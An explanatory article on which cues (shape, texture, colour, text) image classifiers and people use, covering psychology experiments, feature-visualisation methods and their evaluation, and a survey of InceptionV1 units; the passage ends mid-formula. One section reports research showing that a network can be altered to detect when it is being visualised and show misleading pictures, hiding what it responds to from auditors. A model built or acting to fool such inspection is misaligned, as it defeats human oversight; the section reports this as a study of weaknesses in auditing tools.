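# Text, shape, texture and colour as cues for vision models, as seen through feature visualisation

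## The cues in an image and how people and networks use them

A cue is a kind of information in an image that can help to identify its content, such as an object's outline, surface pattern or colour, or the words on it. People combine several cues when they recognise things, and so do the neural networks that sort, search and describe photographs. To find out which cues a network has learned to use, researchers use feature visualisation, a set of methods for generating images to which a chosen part of the network responds strongly. Many of these images contain letters, curves, fur or page-like patterns where a person might have expected a patch of colour. They suggest that models use text and shape, while humans use colour. Psychologists were already arguing in the 1980s about whether people rely on colour to recognise things.

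### The cues in one photograph

A photograph of a ripe banana with a brand sticker contains several kinds of cues. Global shape is the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts, such as the banana's long, bent outline. Local shape is the contours of parts within a small region, such as the stub of the stem or the rim of the sticker. Texture is repeated fine surface pattern, such as the banana's brown speckling, though fur and woven cloth have much more of it. The other cues are the yellow colour, the position of the fruit in the frame, and the written text of the brand name.

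None of these cues is enough to identify the object alone. Yellow also fits a lemon or a taxi, and the company on the sticker may sell pineapples too. Different kinds of damage to an image remove different cues, which makes experiments possible. Printing the image in black and white removes only the colour. Heavy blur removes the texture and the lettering but leaves the colour and a rough outline. Cutting the image into tiles and shuffling them destroys the global shape but keeps most of the texture and all of the colour.

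### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a network that takes an image and scores each class in a fixed list. Each pixel in the image has three numbers, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network, or CNN, processes these numbers with filters. A filter is a small block of weights, for instance three pixels high, three wide and three colour channels deep. At every place in the image the network multiplies the weights (w) by the pixel values under them (x), adds up the products together with a constant (b), and typically sets negative results to zero:

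activation = max(0, Σ w·x + b)

The grid of results that one filter produces across the whole image is called a channel. A "unit" is either a channel or a single neuron, which is one filter at one place in the image. A unit's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds.

A filter's sensitivity to colour depends on how its weights are spread over red, green and blue. Suppose, for simplicity, that a filter covers a single pixel and that b is zero. With weights of 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, it gives 165 on a banana yellow of (230, 200, 50) and 0 on a grey of (160, 160, 160). With a weight of one third on each channel, it gives 160 on both. Turning the photograph grey therefore reduces the yellow-sensitive filter's output to 0 but doesn't change the brightness filter's output. Trained CNNs contain both kinds of filter.

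Each later layer applies its own filters to the channels of the layer before it. Its units draw on a wider region of the image and can respond to combinations, such as edges that form a curve or curves that form a stem. The last layer computes a score s(k) for each class k as a weighted sum of the activations that reach it. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), where the sum runs over all classes j.

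A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for the input size above. It converts each patch into a list of numbers with a code for its position. In every layer, the network then combines information from each patch with information from every other patch, in proportions it computes from their contents. Opposite ends of the banana can therefore affect each other's representation from the first layer on, whereas a CNN with small filters needs many layers to connect them.

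Training sets the weights, which start out random. The network processes a photograph with a known label, and the training program computes a penalty, −log p(correct class), which is large when the correct class got a low probability. This formula has no term for shape or colour. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats the process over many passes through the training photographs.

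Most of the classifiers discussed below were trained on a widely used subset of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The classes include banana, lemon and well over a hundred breeds of dog. Green and yellow bananas get the same label.

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together and dissimilar otherwise. To classify a photograph, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and chooses the closest match. A caption may state an object's colour or repeat the brand name on its sticker, so CLIP's training can reward the use of colour and lettering in ways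 that training on class labels alone does not. CLIP is a vision-language model, which means it handles images and text together. Other vision-language models answer questions about an image in words.

### Representation, reliance and preference

A network can have a unit for yellow, and so represent colour, without its class scores depending on that information. The unit may have little weight in the score for banana, or other units may produce the same score without it.

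Researchers measure how much a model relies on a cue by removing it, for example by turning all the test photographs grey, and recording how much the model's accuracy falls. They often report relative accuracy, which is the accuracy on the altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals. A model that scores 80% on colour photographs and 76% on grey ones has a relative accuracy of 0.95. This test can understate the use of a cue, because when shape and colour are each enough to identify an object, removing one of them lowers accuracy only a little.

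A preference between cues can be seen only when they disagree. In a cue-conflict test, the experimenter shows an image whose two cues point to different answers, such as the outline of a banana filled with the skin of an orange, and records which answer is given. Conflicting cues affect people too. In the Stroop effect, people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word names a different colour. A model may follow texture in nearly every conflict and still do well on silhouettes when no other cue contradicts them, so preferring one cue doesn't prove that a model can't use another.

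Experiments on how people use colour mostly test how much they rely on it, and sometimes what happens when it conflicts with other cues. They usually measure how long people take to answer correctly, because people make few mistakes with clear pictures of common things. A 50-millisecond delay in a person's answer has no exact equivalent in a classifier's accuracy.

### What colour does for human recognition

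*Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) proposed an influential theory of object recognition that does not require colour. In this theory, people split the image of an object at its deep concavities into simple volumes such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. There are at most 36 kinds of volume, and properties of edges are enough to tell them apart. Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju tested the idea in 1988 by timing people as they recognised 29 objects in either colour photographs or simple line drawings. They found no systematic difference. People named the photographs 11 milliseconds faster but made somewhat more errors. Colour did not help even with objects that three judges had rated as having a characteristic colour.

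The choice of objects and pictures may have favoured this result. Wurm, Legge and colleagues (1993) pointed out in *Color Improves Object Recognition in Normal and Low Vision* that 25 of the 29 objects were man-made with well-defined geometry, such as cameras and hairdryers. A line drawing also supplies the edges ready-made, which could offset whatever a photograph gains from colour. Wurm and colleagues instead used 21 kinds of food, each in several poses (a single banana, a bunch, slices), and made grey versions that matched the brightness of the colour images at every pixel. People with normal sight and people with low vision both named the foods faster in colour.

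The reason colour helped was less clear. Wurm and colleagues expected it to help more in blurred images, which contain less shape information, but found no significant increase. They also computed how informative each food's colour was. Spinach is reliably green, for example, but so are many other vegetables, so its colour does little to identify it. Colour did not help more for foods whose colours were more informative, and they concluded that it probably acts at an early, sensory stage rather than through people's knowledge of what colour things are.

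Tanaka and Presnell (1999) disagreed in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*. Colour diagnosticity is the degree to which a colour is associated with a particular object, and they argued that a study of foods alone, most of which have strong colour associations, covered too narrow a range to detect its influence. To widen the range, they gave 30 students the names of 48 objects and ten seconds per object to list three perceptual features. Afterwards the students also stated each object's typical colour. All of them said bananas were yellow, and 83% listed yellow first. All of them also said tables were brown, but none listed brown first, which shows that a colour can be typical of an object without distinguishing it from others. Of seven objects that Biederman and Ju had counted as diagnostic, only the banana passed this stricter test.

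Tanaka and Presnell then compared twelve objects of high diagnosticity (lemon, fire engine, carrot and the like) with twelve of low diagnosticity (lamp, hammer, dog). In a naming experiment with 36 students, colour sped up the high group and made no difference to the low group. In a further experiment 30 students read a name and then judged whether a picture matched it. For this the researchers chose a new low group whose grey pictures took about as long to recognise as those of the high group, so that a difference in shape could not explain the result. The mean times were:

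| Objects | Usual colour | Grey | Wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| High diagnosticity | 612 ms | 667 ms | 718 ms |
| Low diagnosticity | 630 ms | 635 ms | 662 ms |

The usual colour thus saved 55 milliseconds on the high group and a wrong one added 51, while the differences in the low group were not reliable. The effect varied between objects. The banana took 564 milliseconds in yellow, 620 in grey and 619 in a wrong colour, but in the naming experiment the yellow banana was 14 milliseconds slower than the grey one. Only carrot, corn and lemon were consistently faster in colour across the tasks. Eight of the twelve high-diagnosticity objects were also fruit or vegetables, which tend to resemble one another in shape, so even with the matched group the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of a highly diagnostic colour from the effect of being a natural object.

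Error rates are the closest parallel to tests of classifiers. Across all 24 objects in the naming experiment, people got 3% wrong in colour and 7% wrong in grey, for a relative accuracy in grey of about 0.96. The conditions were easy because each object stood alone on a white background and the students had read the list of names beforehand. On a plain background, people also do not need colour to separate an object from its surroundings. Wurm and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment in which people looked for a tank, a jeep or a soldier hidden in a real landscape. They were faster and more accurate with colour slides, and the advantage grew as the slides became blurrier.

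*The role of color in object recognition* (Bramão and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, found an overall effect of colour on object recognition of d = 0.28. The statistic d expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations; by the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was 0.43 for objects with a diagnostic colour and a marginal 0.18 for other objects. Studies of naming gave 0.36. Diagnosticity moderated the effect more than any other factor examined, which favours Tanaka and Presnell's account, although colour helped with man-made things as well as fruit.

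Colour also helps people recognise scenes that have a typical colour, such as beaches and forests. *Color Influences Fast Scene Categorization* (Oliva and Schyns, 1996) compared such scenes with scenes that have no typical colour, showing both in normal colours, abnormal colours and grey. *Diagnostic colors mediate scene recognition* (2000), by the same pair, examined how colour and brightness together let a viewer recognise a scene at a glance. According to a review by Tanaka, Weiskopf and Williams (2001), people recognised coasts, canyons, deserts and forests best in their normal colours, less well in grey, and worst in the wrong colours. They recognised cities, roads, shopping areas and bedrooms equally well in all three versions. *Diagnostic colours contribute to the early stages of scene categorization* (Goffaux, Jacques and colleagues, 2005) found the same order in speed and accuracy,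 and matching differences in electrical brain responses from about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which suggests that colour is part of the first impression of such a scene.

People do use colour to recognise objects, but they rely more on shape. *The relative contribution of shape and colour to object memory* summarises research in which young children who learn a new noun for an object extend it to other objects of the same shape, not to those of the same colour or texture. Wurm and colleagues note that about 4% of the population have deficient colour vision, and that many of them discover it only when they take a test. Tanaka and colleagues describe object recognition as driven mainly by shape, with colour in a supporting role for objects and scenes that have a characteristic colour. A blue rabbit, for example, is still recognisably a rabbit. They make an exception for things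 without a fixed form, such as water and sand, where the surface matters more than the shape. How much colour helps also depends on the alternatives, since yellow distinguishes a lemon from a lime but isn't needed to tell a lemon from a pineapple.

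## How feature visualisation works and how far it can be trusted

Researchers can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the response of any unit in a network. Feature visualisation repeats this calculation hundreds or thousands of times to build up an image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) introduced a widely used version and applied it to InceptionV1, a CNN that won the 2014 ImageNet competition.

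### From noise to an image

The procedure starts from an image of random noise. The researcher chooses an objective, a number computed from the network's activations that the image should maximise. The objective can be the activation of one neuron or of a whole channel. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images. DeepDream, which exaggerates whatever a layer already responds to, uses the sum of the layer's squared activations.

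To picture a class, a researcher can optimise an image for either the class's score or its probability after the softmax function. The images can differ because a class's probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. For example, an image can raise the probability of "banana" by containing less evidence for a lemon. Olah and colleagues got better images from the scores, though they note that softmax may simply make the optimisation harder.

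The program then computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one number for each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image. Each number measures how fast the objective would rise if that value increased slightly. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the image:

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

where x is the image, a(x) is the objective and η sets the size of the step. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 such steps for each image. In practice the method also needs some way to keep the image reasonably natural, such as a penalty:

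x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x* is the finished image, R(x) is a penalty that is large for images with unnatural properties, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the activation.

Searching a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most would be simpler than optimisation, but Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation has the advantage of separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Dogs' eyes usually appear on dogs' faces, for instance, so photographs may not show whether a unit responds to an eye alone or only to the whole face.

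Optimisation usually produces one extreme image, but a unit may respond to many kinds of things. Olah and colleagues therefore also generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For each image, the program measures how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places, and the term grows as these measurements differ more between images. Rewarding differences can reveal more of what a unit responds to, but it can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

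### Noise and how to suppress it

Without a penalty or other constraint, the resulting image is mostly fine-grained, meaningless static that still activates the unit strongly. Each pixel value has only a tiny effect, but the effects add up. If moving one value by a single step on the scale from 0 to 255 adds 0.001 to the activation, moving all 150,528 values by one step, each in the direction that helps, adds about 150. The objective doesn't require neighbouring pixels to change together, so the activation can rise without the image forming an edge or a surface.

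The architecture of CNNs adds patterns of its own. A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. The gradient therefore tends to be stronger at every second pixel, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation for the noise, which they say they do not fully understand. They also link the noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer.

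One remedy is to penalise high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. R(x) can add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, or the program can blur the image slightly after each step. Both methods suppress real edges as well as noise. A bilateral filter reduces the damage somewhat because it smooths an image while preserving its stronger edges.

Transformation robustness means randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step, so that the image has to activate the unit on average over many small changes. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, while a curve or a patch of fur still activates the unit. Olah and colleagues added a 16-pixel border, shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels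 and then cut off the border.

Olah and colleagues also had the program adjust waves instead of pixels, using the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and form its broad light and dark areas, while high-frequency waves form its fine detail. In photographs, most of the energy is in the low frequencies. The waves were scaled so that a step of a given size changes a low-frequency wave more than a high-frequency one. Smooth structures then develop sooner than static.

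Olah and colleagues treated colour in a similar way, using a step called colour decorrelation. The red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together, because most differences within a photograph are differences in brightness. They measured these correlations in the training photographs and had the program adjust three uncorrelated quantities, which it then converted back into red, green and blue.

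Neither change of coordinates alters which image has the highest activation. They change the path the optimisation takes, and it is unclear whether they also change the image it ends on. Olah and colleagues found that their images kept improving very slowly with more steps, so a finished visualisation is usually the image the program had reached when someone stopped it.

Stronger constraints make more realistic pictures. Some researchers use a second network, trained to imitate photographs, and search only among the images it can generate. The results can look almost like photographs, but it is hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the generator.

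### What the settings do to colour

The colours in a visualisation depend partly on these settings. Some algebra shows how decorrelation can make them duller. Let C be the covariance matrix of red, green and blue in the training photographs, and let L be a matrix with LLᵀ = C that converts the uncorrelated quantities into colour values. If g is the gradient for one pixel's colours and η is the step size, an ordinary step changes that pixel by ηg. A step in the uncorrelated quantities changes it by ηLLᵀg = ηCg.

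If each colour has a variance of 1 and each pair of colours has a covariance of 0.9, a gradient towards more light, g = (1, 1, 1), becomes (2.8, 2.8, 2.8). A gradient towards red and away from green, g = (1, −1, 0), becomes (0.1, −0.1, 0). Compared with an ordinary step, the change in brightness is multiplied by 2.8 and the change in the red–green difference by 0.1, a 28-fold shift towards brightness. These figures are illustrative, and Adam, the optimisation algorithm that Olah and colleagues used, would change the ratio. But wherever the three colours are strongly correlated, decorrelation favours brightness over contrasts of hue. If the program stops early, the picture for a colour-sensitive unit can be rather grey.

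A visualisation without colour can also be accurate for a colour-sensitive neuron. Olah and colleagues combined a "black and white" neuron with a mosaic neuron to get a black-and-white mosaic. If colour lowers a "black and white" neuron's response, the neuron depends on colour even though its visualisation has none.

Vivid colour is just as hard to interpret. The earlier single-pixel filter, with weights of 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, responds most strongly to pure yellow, (255, 255, 0), with an activation of 255. A second filter that differs only in its blue weight, −0.01, has the same strongest input and activation, so the two visualisations are identical. On a grey pixel of (160, 160, 160), however, the first filter gives 0 and the second gives 158.4. The second barely distinguishes yellow from white, but maximisation still removes all the blue because doing so slightly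 raises the activation.

The random transformations do not correct for this, because they shift, rotate and rescale the image but never change its hue. A pattern therefore has to keep activating the unit when it moves slightly, but not when its colours change. How vivid the colours are in a visualisation thus doesn't prove whether a model relies on colour. The settings also affect other cues. For example, a strong penalty on high frequencies can weaken the fur in the picture of a unit that responds to fur.

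### Activation atlases

Networks represent most things with combinations of units, and there are far too many possible combinations to visualise. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by collecting combinations that actually occur when InceptionV1 processes photographs. The method has five steps:

1. The program runs one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network. In each photograph it picks one place at random, away from the edges, and records the activations of all the channels in the chosen layer at that place. This gives one million lists of numbers, each with perhaps 512 entries.
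2. An algorithm called UMAP or t-SNE assigns each list a point on a flat map, so that similar lists usually lie close together.
3. The program lays a grid over the map and averages all the lists that fall within each cell.
4. For each average it generates an image that produces a similar pattern of activations. This is feature inversion, which uses the same optimisation as before but aims at a whole pattern instead of a single unit.
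5. It labels each cell with the class whose score that average pattern most supports, using the gradient of the score as an approximation.

For the objective in the fourth step, Carter and colleagues multiplied the dot product h·v by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v, where v is the average pattern and h is the pattern that the generated image produces. They included the cosine, which is largest when the two patterns have the same proportions, because an image could increase the dot product by making some activations very large, whether or not the overall pattern matched.

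An atlas gives an overview of a layer, but it can contain only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 were often enough. The layout also depends on the method chosen, as UMAP and t-SNE can produce different maps of the same data. Neighbouring cells may seem to change smoothly from one thing to another even if the path is not smooth in the original 512 dimensions. Maps of different layers are hard to compare because similar features appear in unrelated places.

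Averaging matters most for colour. If a grid cell contains activations from both red and green apples, its picture may show neither colour clearly, even though the network distinguishes them. Carter and colleagues warn more generally that a poor choice of cell size can hide important features. Atlas images are also regularised in the same way as other visualisations, so the caution about vivid and dull colours applies to them too.

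### MACO and VITAL

The 2017 method works less well on many newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to visualise all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer. The resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs, which was not the case for older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO, prevents this excess.

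Each wave in the Fourier transform has a magnitude, r, which is its strength, and a phase, φ, which determines where its peaks and troughs fall. MACO sets the magnitudes to their averages over natural photographs and lets the program change only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random transformation and E is the average over these transformations. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO needs no penalty, and the only transformations it needs are cropping the image (to about a quarter of it on average) and adding random noise.

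The images look more natural, but they activate the target less. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and the noise, the class score in one vision transformer rose from about 5 to 11.7, while the images moved further from real photographs of the class. They acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to show what a model has learned, for instance when the model relies on a misleading cue. The constraint also affects colour. If the program fixes the magnitudes separately for each colour channel, it fixes how much each channel varies across the image, and the network can influence only where that variation appears.

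Fel and colleagues found "phantom" objects in their feature visualisations of a vision transformer and took them as a sign that the model was insensitive to hue. They suggested that the random changes made to images during training could explain this insensitivity.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the generated image until the activations inside the network have roughly the same distribution as they do for a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the reference images are randomly chosen photographs of that class, and for an inner unit they are the crops of photographs that activate it most.

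VITAL compares two distributions by sorting a channel's activations by size, separately for the generated image and the reference images, and then taking the mean squared difference between values of equal rank. This discourages the repetitive patterns common in older visualisations, because an image with thirty dogs' eyes would produce many more high values in an eye-detecting channel than a photograph of one dog.

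For inner units, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit's response. Without this weighting, the visualisation of a unit that responds to birds' beaks might include grass, because many photographs of birds contain grass.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet50, a CNN with 50 layers. The network assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's images, 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of those from the 2017 method. CLIP, which was not used to generate the images, recognised 66.6%, 12.9% and 6.7% of them respectively, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. MACO did much better in tests by Fel and colleagues, where six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the images it generated for a related network. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, so such scores evidently depend heavily on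 the setup.

VITAL's images also depend on the reference photographs more than they might appear to. When Görgün and colleagues kept the network and class the same but added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, the share of generated images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of the generated images correctly.

This limits what VITAL can show about colour. Matching only the earliest layers reproduces mainly colours and textures, and matching later layers adds more shape. A banana in such an image may therefore be yellow only because the reference bananas were yellow. Relevance weighting should reduce this problem, but the main class images do not use it.

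The images can also be misleading about shape. VITAL sorts the activations before comparing them, which discards their positions, so it does not directly control how parts fit together. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in an image of a Persian cat and trouble with complex scenes such as an ambulance. A jumbled object in one of these images is therefore weak evidence that the network itself ignores global shape.

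### How much the pictures help people

A visualisation that explains a unit should help someone predict what the unit will do. Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two images would activate a unit more. People who were shown visualisations from the 2017 method were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With dataset examples, they were more accurate, faster and more confident. This was true across most layers, and for both experts and lay people.

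People might succeed at this task just by noticing which image looks more like the examples. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested whether people could predict how a change to an image would affect a unit's activation. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

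Each person saw one kind of reference material for the unit: nine visualisations, nine dataset examples, a mixture of the two, dataset examples with everything blurred except the most important part, or nothing. The study recruited 323 people online and analysed 50 in each group. Each answered 18 main questions, and two of the researchers also took the test as experts. The percentages of correct answers were:

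| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Dataset examples | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred dataset examples | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The visualisations helped by only about seven percentage points, and dataset examples helped the online participants just as much. Simple rules did nearly as well without any information about the unit. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose covered area had less variation. Results also differed greatly between units. One of the easier units appeared to respond to a yellow and black pattern.

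The design is limited for studying colour because Zimmermann and colleagues filled each square with the average colour of the pixels it covered. This removed the edges and texture in that area but kept its overall colour, so the activation of a unit that responded to a plain patch of yellow might hardly have changed. The experiment shows how well people can locate the important part of an image, but it doesn't test whether they know which cue in that part matters.

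Fel and colleagues adapted the same test for MACO, using 19 classes in three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer). In a pilot study, people who saw no visualisations got 83% right, because one of the squares often covered only background, so the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. They then analysed answers from 174 people, who saw visualisations from the 2017 method, MACO images, MACO images with their less important areas faded out, or no visualisations.

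The plain MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with seeing nothing, and the faded version by about 2.0. With the plain images, someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 79% of the time. Visualisations from the 2017 method brought no significant improvement over seeing nothing. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. MACO therefore improved on the older visualisations, but the study had no group that saw dataset examples, which had helped people more than visualisations in the earlier work.

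Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL. In the first, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name or a set of dataset examples, and described other images in their own words. VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings as the other methods, and the descriptions of its images were closer to the correct class names. In the second, 42 people took a multiple-choice test on four classes and nine inner units. For the inner units, they answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. For the classes, the figures were 100%, 92.9% and 90.5%.

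These results show that people find VITAL's images easier to recognise. They are weaker evidence that the images explain the network, because some of the tasks favour images that resemble the dataset examples for a unit, and VITAL builds its images from such examples. A person could do well at these tasks without learning more than the dataset examples alone would have taught them.

### Manipulated pictures and different paths

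Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be entirely unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that behaves differently during visualisation. One part of it, E, is a classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a visualisation in progress. This is an easy distinction, since the optimisation starts from noise and never arrives at a photograph, and E was right 99.49% of the time. The new unit's activation, A, then combines two existing units, such as D for doughnuts and F for feathers:

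A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualisations of the entire last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a fixed pattern in place of D, they could make the visualisations show anything, including the Mona Lisa.

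Their second method needs no classifier. It adds filters that stay at zero for natural images and become active only at the much higher activations that visualisation produces. They used it to give all 512 units in one layer of ResNet50 nearly identical visualisations without changing the model's accuracy. A separate technique, Gradient Slingshots, also changes a model's visualisations while leaving its behaviour nearly the same. A company could in principle use such methods to hide what its model responds to, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that auditors should not rely on visualisations of a model that someone else trained.

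Most researchers study networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether such a network processes visualisations in the same way as photographs. They generated an image for each class in an ordinary InceptionV1 and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. They set 1 as the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 as that between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the picture of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as it resembled photographs of aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

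Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a picture of a cat need not have the lighting or background of a photograph. But the difference persisted in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units for parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues take this to mean that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs. They examined visualisations of whole classes, where the correct answer is known, so their result applies less directly to visualisations of inner units, which aim to show a single feature rather than everything a class contains.

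They also proved a limit on what can be reliably predicted from any such picture. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, and wants to predict its activation for a new image. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method using this information can guarantee a smaller error, because another function always exists with the same extremes and a sufficiently different value elsewhere. The information isn't even enough to tell reliably whether the new activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. Exceptions include constant functions, straight-line functions of a single number, and, for that last question, functions that can change only slowly.

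For example, the two filters for yellow both reach their highest activation, 255, on pure yellow and their lowest, 0, on pure blue, yet only one responds to grey. To know whether a unit relies on colour, a researcher needs to know how it responds to images without colour, and can't work that out from the images that activate it most and least. However, the proof concerns the worst case. Trained networks may be much more regular than that, and people who see visualisations predict activations better than chance.

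### Checking a visualisation

Users of the method can reply that a visualisation is a hypothesis about a unit, which dataset examples, weights and test stimuli can support or refute. Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues also consider it useful for exploration, though not for confirmation. They recommend combining it with dataset examples and other methods, but caution that a network's dataset examples can be manipulated too.

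*Feature Visualization* gives an example of such checking. The first image for one unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several different images. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that fur was the common element. The dataset examples broadly fit this interpretation, but they included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. These examples therefore made texture more plausible than shape, but could not separate the effect of texture from that of colour.

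The weights provide a second check on whether a unit responds to colour. In the first layer, they show whether a filter treats red, green and blue differently, as the filters for yellow do. In deeper layers, a researcher can trace which earlier units feed into a unit and whether any of them are sensitive to colour. This works even if the colours in the visualisation are dull, but it becomes harder as the number of connections grows.

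Test stimuli are the most direct check, because they show what the network does with new images. An atlas led Carter and colleagues to suspect that InceptionV1 used the same features for the red stitching on a baseball as for the teeth and pink mouth of a great white shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". They then tried ten such objects on 1,000 photographs each. The answer changed to the predicted class in about two photographs out of five, and in about half when they could choose the best corner and size. The tests thus confirmed a weakness that the atlas had suggested, though Carter and colleagues tested only one model and say that not every comparison of classes reveals such a weakness. The experiment did not show whether the colour of the stitching or its shape produced the effect. Pasting in a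 grey copy of the same baseball would help to tell.

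## What visualisations of ImageNet classifiers show

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI surveyed the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, counting each channel as one unit. The network has twelve layers before its class scores if each block of parallel filters counts as one layer. They grouped the units into families that respond to similar things, based on visualisations, dataset examples and the weights that connect each unit to the layers before and after it.

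### From edges to fur

| Layer | Channels | Main families, with shares where known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Edges and colour contrasts (together 85%) |
| 2 | 64 | Edges and colour contrasts that depend less on exact position, coarse patterns |
| 3 | 192 | Lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures, colour contrasts |
| 4 | 256 | Changes from fine to coarse detail (15 units, 6%), black and white against colour (9 units, 4%), curves, small circles, triangles, eyes |
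| 5 | 480 | Curves, circles, spirals and related shapes (30 units, 6%), object boundaries, fur, small heads, colour contrasts |

The 85% for the first layer comes from *Distill*, an article about the survey in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. The edge detectors in this layer are Gabor filters, which have stripes of positive and negative weights and respond to edges at a particular angle. Colour-contrast filters have positive weights for one colour and negative weights for a roughly complementary one, such as blue and yellow. Colour is therefore among the first things the network extracts from an image.

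A Gabor filter responds to an edge only when the brighter side falls on the filter's positive weights. If d is the difference in brightness across the edge, one filter gives max(0, d), and a second filter with the sign of every weight reversed gives max(0, −d). Some units in the second layer add the outputs of such pairs. Because max(0, d) + max(0, −d) = |d|, these units respond to the edge whichever side is brighter.

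Units in the third layer join edges into lines, corners and tiny curves. By the fifth layer, there are units for spirals and S-shapes, and crude detectors for small heads. Other units detect fur that parts like the hair on a person's head, by combining earlier fur units so that the strands converge. The survey links these to the many dogs in ImageNet.

The shares are approximate, because the researchers defined the families by hand and had little confidence in some of them. They examined a few families in great detail but spent only a few minutes on many units. The fifth layer also has many units that fit no simple description, including some that respond to parts of animals and to many other things.

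### Two circuits

A circuit is a group of units together with the weights that connect them. One of the simplest in the survey produces the black-and-white detectors in the fourth layer. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from units that respond to colours:

activation = max(0, b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …)

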